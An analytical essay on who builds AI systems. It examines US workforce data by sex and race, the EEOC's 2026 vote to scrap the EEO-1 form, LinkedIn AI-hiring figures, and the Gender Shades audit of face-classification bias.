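An employer can have a low ratio because it turns women away or because few women apply, so the size of the gap alone doesn't prove discrimination. The EEOC thinks discrimination "likely contributes" to the low numbers in high-tech work, based on the size of the gaps, other research and its own experience of enforcing the law. That is a reasonable suspicion from people who handle the complaints, but TechTarget points out that the commission's report doesn't explain why the shares have stayed flat.

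Parity doesn't rule out discrimination. Suppose 20 women and 80 men apply for 20 jobs, and 12 of the women and 24 of the men are qualified. The company hires 4 of the qualified women and 16 of the qualified men. Women are 20 per cent of both applicants and recruits, a ratio of 1, yet the company has hired a third of the qualified women and two-thirds of the qualified men.

A team can also lack one group without being homogeneous. Suppose one team of ten has five Asian, four white and one Hispanic member, and another has eight white and two Black members. Two people picked at random will differ in race or ethnicity 64 per cent of the time in the first team and 36 per cent of the time in the second, although Black workers' share of the second team is 1.7 times their share of the whole workforce.

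Technical teams in the United States often resemble the first of these. Stanford HAI finds that nonresidents earned 67 per cent of AI-related software master's degrees and 55 per cent of doctorates in 2024. Even white students were somewhat underrepresented below doctoral level compared with graduates in all subjects. West and colleagues call the places that build large AI systems "extremely white, affluent, technically oriented, and male". "Technically oriented" and "male" fit the figures better than "white" and "affluent" do.

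This matters for the argument about neglected users, which combines two complaints. One is that everyone on the team thinks alike, and a mix of engineers from Hyderabad, Shanghai and Ohio ought to help with that. The mix may not help with the other complaint, that nobody on the team knows what a Black patient in rural Mississippi deals with. People of several nationalities can also be alike in class or training, for example if they all took the same degree at one of a handful of universities. Teams may also become less international. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, so teams could become more homogeneous even if they lose no Black members.

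### Is it the pipeline?

People who accept the figures still disagree about the cause. Employers tend to blame the pipeline. This explanation holds only if few women and Black people enter the job market with the qualifications and employers can do little about it.

Women already make up far less than half of computer science students in American high schools. In 2025 only 6.1 per cent of high school students took a basic computer science class, and 33 per cent of those were women, according to NCWIT (2026), an organisation that promotes women's participation in computing. Women's share is lower still among computing graduates, at 25 per cent, and software developers, at 19 per cent. These figures cover different people at different ages, so they don't show how many women leave computing as they get older.

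Among US residents of known race, Black students are 8.6 per cent of the undergraduates enrolled in computer science but 5.2 per cent of those who graduate, according to the Computing Research Association. Women's share is about the same in both groups, at 24.4 and 25.1 per cent. The gap for Black students may exist because more of them have started recently and not yet finished, or because more are dropping out or taking longer. Of these, only a recent rise in enrolment would raise their share of graduates within a few years.

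The shares of women and Black people don't appear to fall at admission to doctoral programmes. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, women made up about a quarter of American applicants and 30 per cent of those who received offers. Black people made up 5.2 per cent of applicants and 6.0 per cent of those with offers. These figures aren't adjusted for the strength of the applicants.

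The second premise is much weaker. Women's share of computer science degrees halved between 1984 and its low point and recovered only in part, which is hard to explain if nobody can influence the supply. West and colleagues also cite a study of Malaysia, where women are half of all computer science students, and students regard the field as a suitable career for a woman because the work happens indoors in an office. Employers also influence the pool. Researchers who sat in on technology companies' recruiting sessions at a West Coast university found that nearly all the presenters were men, and that the women engineers who came rarely spoke or spoke only about company culture. Women in the audience took part more when the presentation was gender-neutral.

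West and colleagues object to the pipeline explanation more broadly. They argue that studies of it survey small numbers of mostly white students at research universities, often blame women's lack of confidence, and give companies an excuse. In 2016 Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that representation in technology would depend on what people could learn in public schools. That year 91 large companies in Silicon Valley had higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial recruits than Facebook.

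This is a good reply to Facebook, but it doesn't settle the question for the whole industry. If the number of Black engineers is fixed, Facebook could have doubled its share by trying harder, but its rivals would then have hired fewer. The comparison also covers all recruits, not just engineers, and Facebook's own figures showed that Black staff were much better represented in sales than in engineering.

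West and colleagues also say that decades of attention to the pipeline have brought little progress. But most of that attention was research, and their own figures suggest that companies spent very little on changing the supply of workers. Of the $500 million that 32 technology companies gave to charitable causes in 2017, $335,000 went to programmes for women and girls of colour. It is therefore difficult to conclude that such programmes have failed.

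### The fall in computing enrolment

The supply is now shrinking. The *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that new computer science majors fell 12.9 per cent in 2025 and new doctoral students 15 per cent, in the departments that the Computing Research Association follows from year to year. Total undergraduate enrolment, which the survey counts a year behind, fell 4.1 per cent, but the number of women fell 6 per cent. Women's share had risen from 20.7 per cent in 2020 to 23.3 per cent in 2024, and these falls imply a drop to about 22.8 per cent, too small a change to alter any of the ratios above. Among new doctoral students, the survey reports a 22 per cent decline for women, though departments also had more students whose sex they did not know.

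Undergraduate enrolment fell again in autumn 2026, by more than 12 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). It is not yet clear whether women or Black students left faster this time.

The Association blames visa and immigration problems for part of the fall, and a drop in foreign students would raise other groups' shares even if their numbers stayed the same. If half of the nonresidents who earned doctorates in 2024–25 had gone elsewhere, the 14 Black graduates would have earned 1.0 per cent of all doctorates instead of 0.7 per cent.

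### Interests, hiring and departures

Another explanation is that fewer women want the work. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) pooled vocational interest questionnaires from about half a million people. Men tended to prefer working with things, and women working with people. The gap was 0.93 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology and means that roughly four in five men scored closer to the "things" end than the average woman did.

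For an interest gap to explain the shortage, computing must also be mainly work with things, and the gap must not itself come from what girls hear about such work. Malaysia is evidence against both assumptions. So is research on American students reviewed by West and colleagues, in which women cared more than men about what software is for and found little room for this in their courses. An interest gap may well explain why women's share of degrees is below half. It doesn't explain why the share was 37 per cent in one decade and 18 per cent in another, unless the gap or the work changed a great deal. Nor does it explain the shortage of Black men, since the questionnaires compared the sexes.

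Experiments with matched applications test hiring more directly than any ratio can. Researchers send employers applications that are alike except for the name, so a difference in replies must come from what the name suggests. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, a relative difference of roughly a tenth. A few companies accounted for much of the gap.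 Contact rates for men and women did not differ significantly on average.

A callback gap as large as the one in Boston and Chicago would by itself lower a representation ratio of 1 to 0.67, close to the ratio for Black high-tech workers compared with the whole workforce. The gap at the large companies would lower it only to about 0.9. Neither experiment covered AI researchers, and a callback is only the first stage of hiring.

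Experiments on hiring women in science have produced conflicting results. In *Science Faculty's Subtle Gender Biases Favor Male Students* (Moss-Racusin et al., 2012), 127 professors evaluated the same application for a job as a laboratory manager, with either a man's or a woman's name on it. They rated the man more competent and offered him more money. In *National Hiring Experiments Reveal 2:1 Faculty Preference for Women on STEM Tenure Track* (Williams and Ceci, 2015), professors choosing between equally strong candidates for a tenure-track post preferred the woman by two to one. The results may differ because professors judge a promising student differently from a proven colleague, or because those in the second study guessed what it was testing. Both studies tested professors, so neither shows what happens at an AI company.

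The makeup of a workforce also depends on who leaves. Suppose a company recruits one woman for every three men each year, and each year 10 per cent of its women and 5 per cent of its men quit. Women will eventually make up about 14 per cent of its staff, although they are 25 per cent of its recruits. The same arithmetic applies to university courses. West and colleagues cite a study of computing students at institutions that mainly serve minorities, in which hostility from male classmates and teachers was a prominent reason for changing subject in every group except white men.

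Glass and colleagues (2013), in *What's So Special about STEM?*, followed American women through their careers and found that those in STEM jobs were much more likely to leave their field than women in other professions, especially in the early years. Few of those who left stopped working altogether, which counts against the idea that family life explains most of the departures. The study compares women only with other women, so estimating how much departures lower women's share of technical staff would also require the rate at which men leave the same jobs.

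## What the workforce figures show, and why fewer are published

Outsiders have four kinds of source on who works at AI companies: a form that employers filed with the US government, the companies' own diversity reports, estimates from LinkedIn profiles, and counts of the people who write research papers. Nobody designed any of these to count the people who build AI systems. Their results differ, mostly because they cover different people. Both the form and the company reports are disappearing.

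### The EEO-1 form

The EEO-1 was the yearly form on which larger American employers reported their staff by sex, race and job category. From 1966, the EEOC required it from companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50. It usually covered more than 50 million workers and 73,000 employers, according to *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* (Savage and Olson, 2026).

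Employers could not skip a year when their numbers looked bad, and they all used the same categories, so the form was the most complete of the four sources. It was also the crudest, with only ten job categories, running from senior executives to labourers and service workers. Software engineers came under "professionals", along with lawyers, accountants and nurses. Suppose a company's professionals are 600 engineers, 20 per cent of them women, and 400 people in law, finance and recruitment, 55 per cent of them women. The form would show that women were 34 per cent of the professionals, but not that they were only 20 per cent of the engineers.

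The law also bars the EEOC from publishing any single company's form, so it publishes totals by industry and type of job. Its public data stop at 2023. In that year, according to Savage and Olson, women across all industries were nearly half of the workforce at the companies that filed and 34.5 per cent of the executives and senior managers, up from 29.2 per cent a decade earlier. White men were a third of the workforce and held 52.7 per cent of those senior jobs. White and Asian women had gained fastest and were no longer underrepresented at the top, but Black women were still sharply underrepresented. A company could therefore report good progress for women in leadership with little change for Black women. West and colleagues made the same criticism of "women in tech" campaigns.

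The EEOC analysed technology separately, and people often misquote one figure from that analysis, the 22.6 per cent given earlier for women. That figure covers the whole high-tech workforce, meaning people in the 56 technical occupations wherever they work. The EEOC distinguishes this workforce from the high-tech sector, meaning the industries that employ many such people. A programmer at a hospital belongs only to the workforce, and a receptionist at a software company only to the sector. Women's share was lower among technical workers inside the sector, who are closest to what this argument means by technical staff.

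The press release the EEOC sent out in September 2024 said that women were "only 4%" of the high-tech workforce in the high-tech sector. The version now on the EEOC's website gives 19.4% in the same sentence and cites the same tables. The 4 looks like a typo for 19.4 with the first digits missing.

Arithmetic also more or less rules out the 4 per cent figure. If half of all high-tech workers are in the sector and women are 4 per cent of them, women would have to be 41 per cent of technical staff everywhere else for the overall share to reach 22.6 per cent. If women are 19.4 per cent of the sector, nearly five times as high a share, they need to be only 26 per cent elsewhere.

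The corrected figure is also close to other counts, such as the 20 per cent that Fortune reported for Google's technical staff in 2017. The EEOC found virtually no change in women's share of the high-tech workforce between 2005 and 2022, and very little in Black workers' share. Black, Hispanic and Asian workers also held a smaller share of managerial jobs than of high-tech jobs as a whole.

### What the companies reported

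For years, technology companies did not publish even their total workforce figures by race and sex. In 2011, Meta (then Facebook) and Amazon were among 20 companies that declined to disclose the race and sex of their staff to CNN, according to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site. HR Brew (2025) traces the change to the civil rights campaigner Jesse Jackson, who pressed the companies in 2014 and told USA Today that the industry had an "opportunity shortage" rather than a talent shortage. Google published its figures that May, Meta followed about a month later, and Amazon was one of the last. Fairchild (2014), in *Why Google voluntarily released dismal diversity numbers*, noted that large companies rarely volunteer information that makes them look bad.

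Unlike the EEO-1 totals, these reports named the company and separated technical staff from everyone else. But each company decided which jobs were technical and who counted as a leader. If a company moves its product designers, half of them women, into a mostly male technical group, women's share of technical staff rises even though nobody has joined or left.

Google's figures for women and for Black staff, which readers tend to compare directly, covered different groups of people. Fortune noted that the company counted women across its worldwide workforce but took its figures on race from the EEO-1, which covers only the United States. A large new office in Bengaluru or Warsaw could therefore change the percentage of women without changing the percentage of Black staff.

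Google's figures form the longest series. The table gives earlier and later shares by the year Google reported them. The later figures come from Zee Business' *Google needs to do more on bridging gender gap* (2018), Bloomberg Línea's *Google Says It Met Leadership Diversity Goals Three Years Before Deadline*, and Arpu's *Google Abandons Diversity Hiring Targets, Citing Legal and Policy Shifts*.

| Share of Google's staff | Earlier | Later | Source |
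|---|---|---|---|
| Women, all staff worldwide | about 30% (2014) | 30.9% (2018) | Fairchild; Zee Business |
| Women, technical staff | 17% (2014) | 20% (2017) | Fortune |
| Women, leadership | 20.8% (2014) | 25.5% (2018) | Zee Business |
| Black workers, all US staff | 2% (2017) | 5.7% (2024) | Fortune; Arpu |
| Black workers, leadership | 2.6% (2020) | 5.2% (2023) | Bloomberg Línea |

Women's share of all staff hardly changed in the first four years, although it rose in technical jobs and in leadership. Black workers' share more than doubled in seven years, from a very low start, but is still about half their share of American jobs.

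Part of a rise like that can come from how employees are counted. The EEO-1 has a separate category for people of two or more races, so an employee with one Black and one white parent is not counted as Black. A company's own report may count the same employee under both. The overall share is also a poor guide to the share among technical staff. In 2017, the Black share of Google's technical staff was half the Black share of its whole workforce. If that ratio held in 2024, the technical share would be about 3 per cent, though that is a guess.

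In 2020 Google set a target of raising the representation of underrepresented groups in leadership by 30 per cent by 2025, and in 2022 it announced that it had done so. Bloomberg Línea's figures are consistent with that claim. The combined Black, Hispanic and Native American share of leadership was 6.8 per cent in 2020 and 10.3 per cent in the 2023 report, a rise of about half, and Black leaders account for most of it. Google (2023) said the year had produced "the most representative Google to date". Bloomberg Línea also points out that the report did not define leadership and that its figures predate the job cuts of early 2023. Without a definition, an outsider can't tell whether these leaders decide what Google builds or run its sales offices.

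Amazon's totals are harder to use, because most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery. Suppose an online retailer has 100,000 office staff, of whom 6 per cent are Black, and 600,000 warehouse workers, of whom 30 per cent are. Black workers would then make up about 27 per cent of the company, more than twice their share of American jobs, and it could fairly be called one of the most diverse employers in technology. But in the offices, where the software is written, their share would be about half the national figure. For a company like this, the EEO-1 is more informative than the total, because it at least puts warehouse workers and engineers in different categories.

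### AI jobs on LinkedIn

None of these figures separates people who work on AI from other engineers. The main source for that is LinkedIn, which has data from its members' profiles. *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why this data is useful: LinkedIn has more than one billion members, and official statistics can be slow to add new occupations and skills.

LinkedIn figures published in August 2026 show that women made up 26 per cent of Americans hired into AI jobs in 2025 and half of those hired into other jobs (Axios, *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*, 2026). CIO Dive and the journalist Cox, writing for The Persistent, add figures for particular roles and for the 27 countries in LinkedIn's study.

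| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US hires into non-AI jobs, 2025 | 50% | Axios |
| US hires into AI jobs, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| US hires as Director of AI, 2025 | 26% | CIO Dive |
| US hires as Head of AI, 2025 | 20% | Cox |
| US hires as Member of Technical Staff, 2025 | 18% | Cox |
| US data annotators | about 50% | Axios |
| Entry-level AI jobs at AI companies | 29% | Cox |
| Leadership roles involving AI, all companies | 31% | Cox |
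| Executive AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% | Cox |

"Member of Technical Staff" is a title that AI laboratories give to people who do both research and engineering. The median advertised salary is $223,000. Data annotators, who label the examples from which AI systems learn, have a median of $51,000. Women are much better represented among annotators, who carry out instructions that others write and so are not builders in the sense used here. Including annotators in a count of "AI jobs" can therefore make women's share look much larger. If a company hires 1,000 members of technical staff to design its models, 18 per cent of them women, and 1,000 annotators, about half of them women, then women are 34 per cent of its AI hires.

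Women's 26 per cent share of AI hires doesn't by itself support Axios's conclusion that the AI boom is widening the divide between men and women in technology. Hires outside AI include nurses, teachers and shop assistants, so the useful comparison is with other engineers. Women make up a smaller share of the high-tech workforce (22.6 per cent) and of software developers (18.6 per cent), so AI hiring looks no more male than the rest of the field, and possibly a little less.

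LinkedIn's adjusted figures are consistent with this. Cox reports that after the analysts adjusted for country, type of role and other factors, women's share was nearly 10 points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs. The raw gap in the United States is 24 points. The two figures cover different countries, but a good part of the raw gap is probably due to AI jobs being mostly engineering jobs.

The same analysis found that women's share of jobs was about 5 points lower at AI companies than at others, and about 15 points lower among top executives than in more junior posts. It counted a company as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs were explicitly AI jobs. Adding these two gaps and the gap between AI and other jobs to women's 13 per cent share of executive AI roles at AI companies gives 43 per cent, a plausible share for ordinary jobs at ordinary companies. Arithmetically, then, the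 three gaps account for the small number of women at the top of AI companies, and the largest, between top executives and more junior posts, is not specific to AI.

These are mostly shares of people hired, which are easily misread as shares of people employed. CIO Dive makes this mistake when it writes that women "held" a fifth of the Head of AI jobs. If a laboratory with 100 researchers, 10 of them women, hires 50 more in a year, 13 of them women, then women are 26 per cent of the hires but only 15 per cent of the staff afterwards. The share of women among new hires shows how a company's workforce is changing, if the people it hires stay.

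The World Economic Forum's (2025) figures are more favourable. Women made up 23.5 per cent of people listing AI engineering skills on LinkedIn in 2018 and 29.4 per cent in 2025. The Forum works with LinkedIn on such research, and *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (Baller and Baird, 2025), which has one author from each organisation, reports on the collaboration.

This measure counts anyone who lists the skills on LinkedIn, whatever their job. A hospital statistician who adds "machine learning" to her profile after a course counts in 2025, though she may never build an AI product, while a researcher at a laboratory who hasn't updated her profile since she was a student may be missing. LinkedIn separates engineering skills such as machine learning and deep learning from "AI literacy", which includes writing prompts, so the rise isn't simply due to people learning to use chatbots. It could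 still come partly from women becoming more willing to list skills they already had.

Both series infer sex from first names, and the errors inflate a small minority's share. If women make up 18 per cent of a group and the method misclassifies 5 per cent of each sex, the measured share of women will be 21 per cent, because the group has more men to misclassify.

A second difficulty is names that suit either sex. Many Chinese given names become ambiguous when written in Latin letters, and many AI researchers are Chinese. If the method can classify only 70 of 100 hires, and 18 of those are women, the reported share of women will be 26 per cent. The true share is 21 per cent if 3 of the other 30 are women, and 30 per cent if 12 are. That 9-point range is wider than the entire 5.9-point rise in the Forum's series.

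### Authors of papers

The counts of conference authors described earlier don't rely on profiles or job titles, and researchers use them because anyone can check the list of papers. But many authors are students and professors, while the product managers and executives who decide what a system is for and when to release it rarely publish. The counts also miss companies that keep their best work secret, however many people they employ.

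Women's measured share also depends on whether one counts people or names on papers. If 80 men write an average of one and a half papers each and 20 women write one each, women are 20 per cent of the authors but 14 per cent of the names. Counts based on papers are a fair guide to who does public research in AI but a poor guide to who shapes products.

### What nobody counts

The recent figures on AI jobs are all about women, and no comparable count of Black workers seems to exist. LinkedIn's method of inferring sex from first names can't easily produce one, because a first name is a much worse guide to race than to sex, and most Black Americans have names that white Americans also have.

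Figures for two related groups give rough limits for the Black share of AI workers. Black people account for 7.4 per cent of the high-tech workforce and 2.6 per cent of computer science doctorates among US residents of known race. CIO Dive reports that 91 per cent of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree, rising to more than 95 per cent in the best-paid positions, and research posts often call for a doctorate. The Black share of AI researchers is therefore probably closer to 2.6 per cent. It could be even lower because many of these researchers come from countries with few Black graduates.

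Outsiders know least about the companies that matter most here. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear never to have published a breakdown of their staff by sex and race, and American law does not require a company to do so when it sells shares to the public. For women, the closest figure is the 18 per cent among new members of technical staff, a title these laboratories use widely. Older technology firms use it too, so the figure describes a kind of job, not any one company. There is no comparable figure for Black staff.

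### The end of the company reports

Meta, Google and Microsoft published no diversity reports in 2025. Meta's last report came out in 2024 and covers its 2023 workforce. Google's *2024 Diversity Annual Report* also covers 2023, and calls making room for diverse perspectives "inseparable from innovation". Microsoft's last report, which was 44 pages long, came out in October 2024, according to Turner's *Microsoft Drops 2025 Diversity Report Amid Wider DEI Retreat*. When Gazetteer SF asked Meta about future reports, a spokesman said the company was undecided and that it depended on "the legal & policy landscape".

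In 2014, a company that published its workforce figures risked criticism for employing too few women and Black people. Savage and Olson write that conservative campaigners and the Trump administration now use the reports to argue that companies unlawfully favour women and minorities. An increase in these groups' representation, which a chief diversity officer would once have shown to the press, might now be used against the company in court. Google gave up its hiring targets for leadership in the same period.

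Some companies have also stopped releasing their EEO-1 forms, which many had begun to publish voluntarily under pressure from shareholders and Democratic officials. According to Andrew Jones of The Conference Board, a business research group, 24 companies in the S&P 100, the largest listed American companies, withheld the form in 2025 after releasing it the year before. Sixty still released theirs. If no company started releasing the form in 2025, more than a quarter of those that had released it the year before stopped.

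The loss makes averages across companies unreliable and leaves them based on less data. Suppose women hold 20 per cent of the technical jobs at the 24 companies that stopped publishing and 26 per cent at the 60 that continued. The average of the published figures would rise from 24.3 to 26 per cent even if no company hired any women. The loss could also lower the average, because a company that fears a lawsuit from white or male employees has most reason to hide its figures if it has hired many women and Black people. A researcher looking only at the remaining 60 can't tell which kind of company stopped.

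Some of the data in the discontinued reports was never available anywhere else. Turner mentions that Microsoft's report compared the pay of different groups and described the people who were leaving the company, which would help to separate the effects of hiring from those of departures. Google's and Meta's last reports describe 2023, so they don't cover the growth in AI hiring since then. CIO Dive puts the number of companies offering AI jobs on LinkedIn at about double what it was that year.

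### The vote to abolish the form

In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the EEO-1, and it held the final vote on 8 December. Both votes were 2 to 1. The July proposal also covered five related forms, including those for trade unions, state and local governments, and schools (EEOC, 2026). According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, tried and failed to extend the public comment period from 30 to 60 days.

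Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, makes several arguments for abolishing the form. She says it isn't needed, since investigators can still subpoena a company's figures in a particular case. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the proposal also held that the commission can enforce the law without the form. Lucas also objects to the cost, which she puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for employers that nobody has accused of anything.

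Lucas's more serious charge is that the figures encourage discrimination. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), she argues that companies published their numbers as part of public commitments after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, then began to choose whom to interview, hire and promote by race or sex. Some paid managers for meeting diversity targets. She says that only a company's lawyers and personnel staff should know these figures, and that requiring the reports raises serious constitutional problems.

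Kotagal replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, the commission's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the form let investigators quickly see which employers deserved attention. Savage and Olson quote a group of former Democratic commissioners and legal officials who called the charge of routine misuse unsupported speculation.

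Gilbride's point about the need for the form seems the stronger. A subpoena helps once the commission suspects an employer. If two software companies in the same city recruit from the same universities, and Black workers are 9 per cent of the professionals at one and 1 per cent at the other, the gap doesn't prove that the second company discriminates. NPR notes that the data are usually not enough for proof, but an investigator can use them to decide where to look. Without the form, the commission has to wait for a complaint. It receives more than 88,000 a year, but rejected applicants rarely know who got the job, so complaints are an especially poor guide to discrimination in hiring.

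The strength of the cost argument depends on whether one looks at the total or the cost per employer. Spread over 73,000 employers, each $100 million is about $1,400 per employer, or $2 per worker. The commission itself spent little. Reed Smith, another law firm, puts contractors' fees at more than $18 million over five years, or about $50 a year per employer.

Lucas's worry about misuse has some basis. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of women hired has a reason to prefer women, which American law forbids just as it forbids preferring men. But it is doubtful that ending the form prevents this. Employers must keep records that might matter in a discrimination case, and Savage and Olson quote a lawyer who advises companies to continue collecting the figures to defend themselves. The executives whose behaviour worries Lucas will therefore still have the numbers, but the commission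 and the public won't unless the commission demands them from a particular company, as it has done in its investigation of whether Nike discriminates against white employees.

Abolishing the form will also make it harder to press companies for disclosure. Shareholders who wanted a company's figures could ask for a document it had already completed, in a format that allowed comparison with its rivals. Now they have to ask for a new report, and the company can choose its categories.

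A later commission could bring the form back, as Kotagal warned employers in July, but it would struggle to fill in the missing years. Reed Smith explains that private employers generally have to keep personnel records for only one year, or until the end of any case that involves them. The gap has already begun, as the commission has not released the figures it collected for 2024, and the employment law firm Littler noted that the system for filing the 2025 figures did not open in May 2026 as expected.

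Some states still have their own reporting rules. California requires private employers with 100 or more employees, at least one of them in the state, to file a yearly pay report, and Barnes & Thornburg advises that this duty continues regardless of federal changes. The rule covers the large AI companies in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, including those that have never published a diversity report, but the state does not release individual companies' reports.

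## Whether builders overlook faults that do not affect them

Complete workforce figures would show who builds AI systems, but not whether those people miss faults that affect others. Step 2 of the argument is that builders notice and prioritise the needs of people like themselves. Noticing a need depends more on knowledge than on goodwill. An engineer may care about Black patients in the South and still not know that the symptom checker misreads "sugar", because nobody in his family uses the word to mean diabetes.

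Sociologists of technology and feminist philosophers both expect gaps of this kind, but for different reasons, and what a company should do depends on the reason.

### Designers who picture themselves as the user

Designers have to settle many details that nobody has researched, such as how a user will word a complaint or how long she will wait before giving up. In *User Representations* (1995), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich described the methods they use, some explicit, such as market surveys and customer trials, and others implicit. In one implicit method, which she called the "I-methodology", designers set aside their professional role and ask what they would want themselves. This is free and gives an immediate answer, but if the designers differ from the users in a way that matters for that detail, the answer will be wrong and the designers will have no sign of the error.

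Suppose our engineer tests the symptom checker by typing "chest pain spreading to my left arm", and the screen correctly turns red. A woman having a heart attack might type "worn out and sick to my stomach since last night". He will test that description only if he has heard someone describe a heart attack that way.

*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004) examines the design of two Dutch "digital cities" of the 1990s, online services laid out like a town, one public and one commercial. Both design teams wanted to reach everybody, but they did little to find out who their users would be and relied on their own tastes and skills. Most of the designers were men who enjoyed exploring computers, and although nobody had set out to exclude women, the services suited people who liked to learn by trying things out.

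Case studies like these show how a team made its decisions, but they have no comparison group. Women with the same training might have made the same mistake in designing the two cities, because women who write software for a living are probably as patient with computers as their male colleagues. If so, the designers made the mistake because they were engineers, not because they were men, and hiring more women engineers would change little.

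Designers also draw on sources other than themselves. In the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas followed, the dealers' wishes and the available data settled most questions, and nobody seems to have asked what they would want as a borrower. Akrich's I-methodology is a good explanation only for the details that no client, dataset or user test has settled. A team of women who designed for themselves would likewise neglect men. The idea therefore supports research on users at least as strongly as it supports a mixed team.

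### Standpoint theory

Sandra Harding, an American philosopher, went further in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), arguing that research, especially on power, should start from the lives of people at the margins. She reasoned that what people know depends on their place in society, and that people with little power are often better able to see how an institution treats them. They have to understand it to get by, while people it suits do not.

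Patricia Hill Collins describes in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986) how Black women who worked as servants in white American homes learned a great deal about their employers' families, while the employers learned very little about theirs. The symptom checker could produce the same imbalance. A patient who has to rephrase her complaint three times learns what kind of English the builders expected. A patient whose first wording works learns nothing about this, and neither do the builders if they all talk like him.

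Critics have asked which women or which Black people have the better view, given how much their lives differ. Susan Hekman argued in *Truth and Method* (1997) that if all knowledge comes from some position in society, it is hard to say from where anyone could judge that one position gives a truer picture than another. Cassandra Pinnick objected in *Feminist Epistemology* (1994) that nobody had gathered data to show that marginalised people do better research. Hardship can also make faults harder to notice. For example, a patient who has never had a good doctor may not realise how poor an AI assistant's advice is.

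Hekman's difficulty matters less in engineering than in social theory, because anyone, whatever their social position, can check whether a program recognises a face. The part of standpoint theory that still applies is an empirical claim about who will think to check.

Harding's version also gives less support for hiring women than people who cite it tend to assume. She thinks a standpoint takes work and reflection and doesn't come automatically with being a woman, and she allows that men can start their research from women's lives. A company could follow her advice by having its staff spend a month in clinic waiting rooms, and hiring women would not by itself mean the company had followed it.

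### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini noticed a fault in face software because it affected her. As a college student she programmed a robot that could not detect her dark-skinned face, so she used her white roommate's face to finish the assignment, as she recounts in *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*. In 2015, as a graduate student at MIT, she had the same problem with other software, which detected her only when she put on a white mask, according to Buolamwini (2019) in TIME. Her experience supports Harding's point about work, because the first time she only worked around the problem.

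*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured this in a related task, telling women from men in photographs, which Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold as a service. Existing collections of test photographs were unsuitable because they showed mostly people with lighter skin, who made up 79.6 per cent of the people in one collection released by the US government and 86.2 per cent in another, called Adience.

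Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries elect many women, and their populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They counted the three palest types as lighter and the other three as darker. Official portraits have a steady pose and good light, so the software probably performed better on them than it would on everyday photographs.

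The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each service assigned to the wrong sex in April and May 2017.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

In numbers of people, IBM's service was wrong about roughly 94 of the 271 darker women and 1 of the 385 lighter men.

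The African portraits were generally poorer in quality than the European ones, which could have caused the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and uniform and about a fifth of the members had lighter skin. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's service misclassifying 23.8 per cent of darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, so the zero error rate for them is less reliable, but the rate for darker women is based on more than 150 faces.

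A builder with no personal blind spot could still miss a gap this large if the test included few of the people affected. The US government collection was 59.4 per cent lighter men and only 4.4 per cent darker women. With the same error rates for each group, Microsoft's service would have had an overall error rate of 2.2 per cent on people in those proportions, compared with 6.3 per cent on the parliamentarians. An engineer who saw 2.2 per cent on a respected test would have had little reason to look further. The true figure would have been higher, because photographs from that collection are harder to classify than portraits. The weak point was the choice of test, which a team without a Black woman could correct.

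People outside the affected groups also found such faults. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2015 government test in which nine programs did between 1.8 and 12.5 per cent worse on women's faces than on men's, and a 2012 study that found police face recognition less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Their own paper, *Gender Shades*, was new in splitting the results by sex and skin type together. Few researchers would have thought of that, and Buolamwini's own experience surely helped.

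The study cannot show that the companies' staff overlooked the fault, because it compares products and has no information on who built them. Engineers at all three companies may have known about the gap and released the products anyway. None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on an existing test. The results for Face++, a Chinese company's service, do not fit neatly with the idea that software works best on faces like its builders', because it did as well on African men as on Nordic men. Buolamwini and Gebru included it partly because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each did better on their own populations, but they tested it on parliamentarians from Africa and northern Europe, so they could not measure its accuracy on Chinese faces.

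Microsoft soon made its service work much better for darker-skinned women by balancing its training data, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review for policymakers by the Federation of American Scientists. Several companies under pressure from outside audits also made repairs quickly after their faults were published. This speed is consistent with the engineers not having known about the faults, but equally consistent with their having known and not thought them urgent.

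### Where face recognition stands now

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a more important use of this technology than guessing a person's sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests systems that do this. For its first study of differences between groups, in 2019, NIST used 18.27 million images, and it has tested new systems continually since then.

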